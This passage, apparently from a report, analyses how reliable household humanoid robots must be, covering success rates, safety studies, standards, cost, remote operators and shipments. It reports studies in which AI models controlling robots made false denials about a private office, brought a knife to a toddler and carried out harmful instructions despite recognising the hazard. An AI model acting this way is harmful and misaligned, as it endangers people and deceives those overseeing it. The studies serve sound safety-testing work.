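The table assumes ten requests a day and independent attempts. Under these assumptions, 80% is good enough for quite a lot of housework. If a robot leaves two towels unfolded, the owner loses only the moment it takes to notice. If it spills a glass of water, wiping the floor might take three minutes. That is three times what a successful trip saves, which is still within the limit. A shattered jug takes longer to clean up and also costs money. Time spent watching the robot reduces the time saved even when nothing goes wrong.

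Rare failures matter more than this average suggests. Two failures a day are 730 a year. If one in a hundred breaks something, the household loses about seven things a year, which some owners would tolerate. Suppose also that one failure in 10,000 injures someone. A single household would go almost 14 years between injuries on average, but a million such robots would cause about 73,000 injuries a year. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones in ordinary homes. But a risk that an early buyer might never notice could still stop a product from spreading.

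A success rate doesn't measure this risk, because two robots that both complete 80% of tasks may fail in quite different ways. Even a successful attempt can do damage. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but grips it hard enough to crush the chips.

### Several tasks in a row

Some requests involve several tasks. Before guests arrive, an owner might ask a robot to clear the table, wash the dishes, dry them, put them away and lay the table again. If each task depends on the one before and has an 80% chance of success, the robot has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing all five.

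The 33% figure again assumes that the tasks succeed or fail independently. If success depends mainly on whether the robot can cope with a particular kitchen, all five tasks will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of completing the series is 80%, the same as for one task. For most real series, the chance is probably between 33% and 80%.

A robot can do much better if it notices its mistakes and corrects them. Let *d* be the share of failures it notices, and suppose that it gets one more try at each of those, with the same chance of success as before. Its chance of completing one task is then:

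*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

If the robot detects three-quarters of its failures and retries once after each, its chance of completing a task is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 92%, and its chance of completing all five doubles to 66%. If it detects every failure, the chance of completing all five rises to 82%. Better detection helps more than extra retries, because a robot that detects only three-quarters of its failures would complete the series just 74% of the time even with unlimited retries.

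The calculation leaves out failures that the robot can't undo, such as a broken plate. It also assumes that the 80% doesn't already include the robot's own corrections. A success rate measured under the rules for a complete task already includes corrections made during the task. Only later corrections would add to it, such as when the robot finds a dirty plate in the cupboard.

Today's language models are not very good at noticing and correcting physical errors. In experiments, Anthropic asked people to use robot dogs to nudge a beach ball back to its starting point. People who steered the dogs by hand learned to do it with some practice, watching where the ball went and adjusting their next command. Claude could walk the dog behind the ball and line it up, but then controlled the ball poorly. Human programmers had the same trouble when they tried to write a program to do the whole job autonomously,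 so part of the difficulty is correcting a moving robot through code.

### When a robot misunderstands a room

Small errors can have physical consequences that they would not have on a screen. Anthropic describes another robot-dog experiment in which a team, using a program largely written by Claude, told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The people made the mistake, and the dog followed its instructions until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off. In a home, there may be nobody close enough to do that.

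The models themselves also make mistakes. In Anthropic's December 2026 study, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the Claude models they tested behaved much worse when controlling a simulated robot than in written tests. The models' failures included bringing a knife to a toddler and making false denials about a private office.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that text-only tests can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be in a robot. A household's actual risk depends on how often such situations come up, which the study doesn't measure because it was designed to expose failures. The false denials would make the robot's errors harder to notice and correct.

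A larger test a month earlier found a similar gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models that control a robot through simple commands. It used 91 simulated tabletop scenes in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm, plus 12 safe scenes for comparison. Ten of the models recognised more than 87% of the hazards when asked only whether an instruction was risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of attempts when controlling the robot.

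In one scene, the instruction was to close a microwave while a cat was in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra identified the risk beforehand, but when it controlled the robot, it hit the cat despite planning to avoid it. In about half of the harmful attempts, the models never mentioned the hazard or whoever was at risk.

In tests, vision-language-action models almost never refused an instruction, and they caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. Chang and colleagues then trained three of the models on scenes without hazards that involved the same kinds of objects and actions. All three completed more of the safe tasks but also caused more harm. A company that raises its robot's success rate toward Wang's 80 percent may therefore make the robot more dangerous unless it also teaches the robot when to stop.

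The test exaggerates the danger in some ways. No hazardous scene had a safe way to finish the task, and the researchers reworded the instructions to disguise the harm or give it an innocent reason. Most household requests are not like this, but parents do leave medicine on tables. In scenes with a poisoning risk, such as one where the instruction was to put medicine within a child's reach, the language models created the hazard in 61.1% of attempts.

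### Safety standards for homes and for robots that can fall

The main international safety standard for household robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2014. It covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots" that move around and handle objects for people. Manufacturers have to identify the hazards their robot poses and reduce the risks, first through its design and then through protective measures and warnings. The standard has no minimum success rate, so a robot could meet it without being useful, and completing 80% of its tasks would not by itself make a robot safe enough to sell.

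Humanoids are harder to stop safely than most machines because they have to balance. An emergency stop can cut the power to most machines and leave them standing still, but a humanoid that loses power on its feet falls over, and Unitree's G1 weighs about 35 kilograms. To stop safely, a humanoid might have to step away from people and kneel first, which takes time and working motors. In 2025 an ISO group began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance. The standard is for workplaces, so it won't settle how a humanoid should stop next to a toddler at home. A household robot on wheels avoids most of this problem, though it can't climb stairs.

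Chang and colleagues chose their hazards using two of the guides that standards writers have on what counts as harm. ISO/IEC Guide 50 covers the dangers that products pose to children. Guide 51 counts damage to property as harm, so a robot that breaks a vase has caused harm under Guide 51.

These documents lack an agreed test of whether an AI model will recognise an unfamiliar danger. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford argue in *Science Robotics* that work on aligning AI with human values is falling dangerously short for robots, and call for more thorough safety frameworks, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). New benchmarks only partly meet this need. *SayDo* (2026), which tests six models on eleven simulated tasks, warns against treating a good score as certification that a model is safe to put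 in a robot.

### Price, remote help and privacy

1X's humanoid NEO is the clearest example of what a household robot costs. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) lists it at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, so the purchase price equals about 40 months of subscription. In October 2026, 1X was still taking pre-orders with a refundable $200 deposit. It planned to begin American deliveries in 2026, start subscriptions later and expand to other countries from 2027. Salvador points out that these plans don't show that many households have the robot.

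The subscription price, about $16 a day, might be acceptable if the robot worked well. The imaginary robot in the earlier table of chores would take over about 47 minutes of an average American's housework each day, so every hour saved would cost about $21, or half that in a household of two adults. Failures, supervision and repairs would raise the cost. If a robot that can do 80% of what its owner wants done is out of order two days a month, it completes only about 75%.

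NEO is not yet autonomous enough for that calculation to apply. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands with touch sensors and force control, which should help with glassware. But Vargas says the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. According to Salvador, NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated jobs.

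Remote help could make a robot useful before it reaches 80%, because an operator can finish what the robot can't. The success rate then determines how much labour the company must pay for. Suppose each robot attempts one task an hour and an operator needs 15 minutes to deal with each failure. At the 56% that Figure's robots achieved, one operator could look after at most nine robots. At 80% the maximum is 20 robots, and at 95% it is 80. In this calculation, every improvement in the success rate makes the service cheaper, with no threshold at 80%.

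The operator also has to see into the home. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO's reliance on operators has raised doubts about users' privacy. Even at an 80% success rate, a household with ten requests a day would need a stranger to look through the robot's cameras about twice a day. Salvador says buyers need to know when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings.

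A slow robot is most useful when its owner is out, but then nobody is there to catch its mistakes. Older and disabled people may benefit most from a household robot, but they may also find it hardest to pick up what it drops. Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots in the care of older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered many types of robot, so they don't show that a humanoid can safely help someone out of a chair.

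### Who is buying humanoids now

Humanoid shipments are growing fast, though no robot has met Wang's definition. IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, up 432% on a year earlier. Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide figures of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The Next Web reported over 40,000 for Chinese makers, which looks doubtful because Counterpoint later counted just over 38,000 worldwide for the first nine months.

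DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure of more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter. If sales continue at that pace, about 54,000 will ship in 2026. Shipments would then have to nearly double every year to reach the 750,000 that IDC forecasts for 2030.

Few of these robots seem to be doing the kind of work Wang describes. Morgan Stanley estimates that about 65% of humanoids went to uses other than productive work. In August, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) pointed to growing use in industry, but Counterpoint attributes most of the latest growth to shops, theme parks and public venues. A robot that greets visitors or dances doesn't need to complete 80% of household chores, and its mistakes often do little harm. Humanoids can therefore sell in the tens of thousands before the ChatGPT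 moment, and we can infer little from those sales about whether households would buy one that completes 80% of tasks.

### Why a factory needs a different threshold

Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics that Salvador cites. Most do a narrow job in a place that engineers have arranged for them. They became common without being able to work in unfamiliar settings, so robots do not need that ability to be widely used in factories.

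BMW's trial of a Figure humanoid in South Carolina shows why reliability matters in a factory. Over ten months in 2025, the robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of work, or roughly 72 an hour. At an 80% success rate, it would have failed about 14 times an hour, and each failure could have held up the welding. Even at 99%, it would have failed about every 83 minutes. At 99.9%, failures would be about 14 hours apart, which a factory could more easily plan around.

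BMW also adapted the factory to the robot by adding safety barriers and partitions and improving the 5G coverage. Few families would alter their homes this way. A factory can also train a robot on its actual parts for weeks, and Wang says a robot with enough training succeeds almost every time in a fixed scene. Speed is a bigger problem, since he says Unitree's robots are still less efficient than people at assembly work.

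A factory manager deciding whether to buy a humanoid would want to know how many parts it handles per hour, how often it stops the line and how long it takes to learn a new job. The share of household tasks it can do in an unfamiliar home would matter mainly for learning time, because a robot that generalises well should need less retraining when the product changes.
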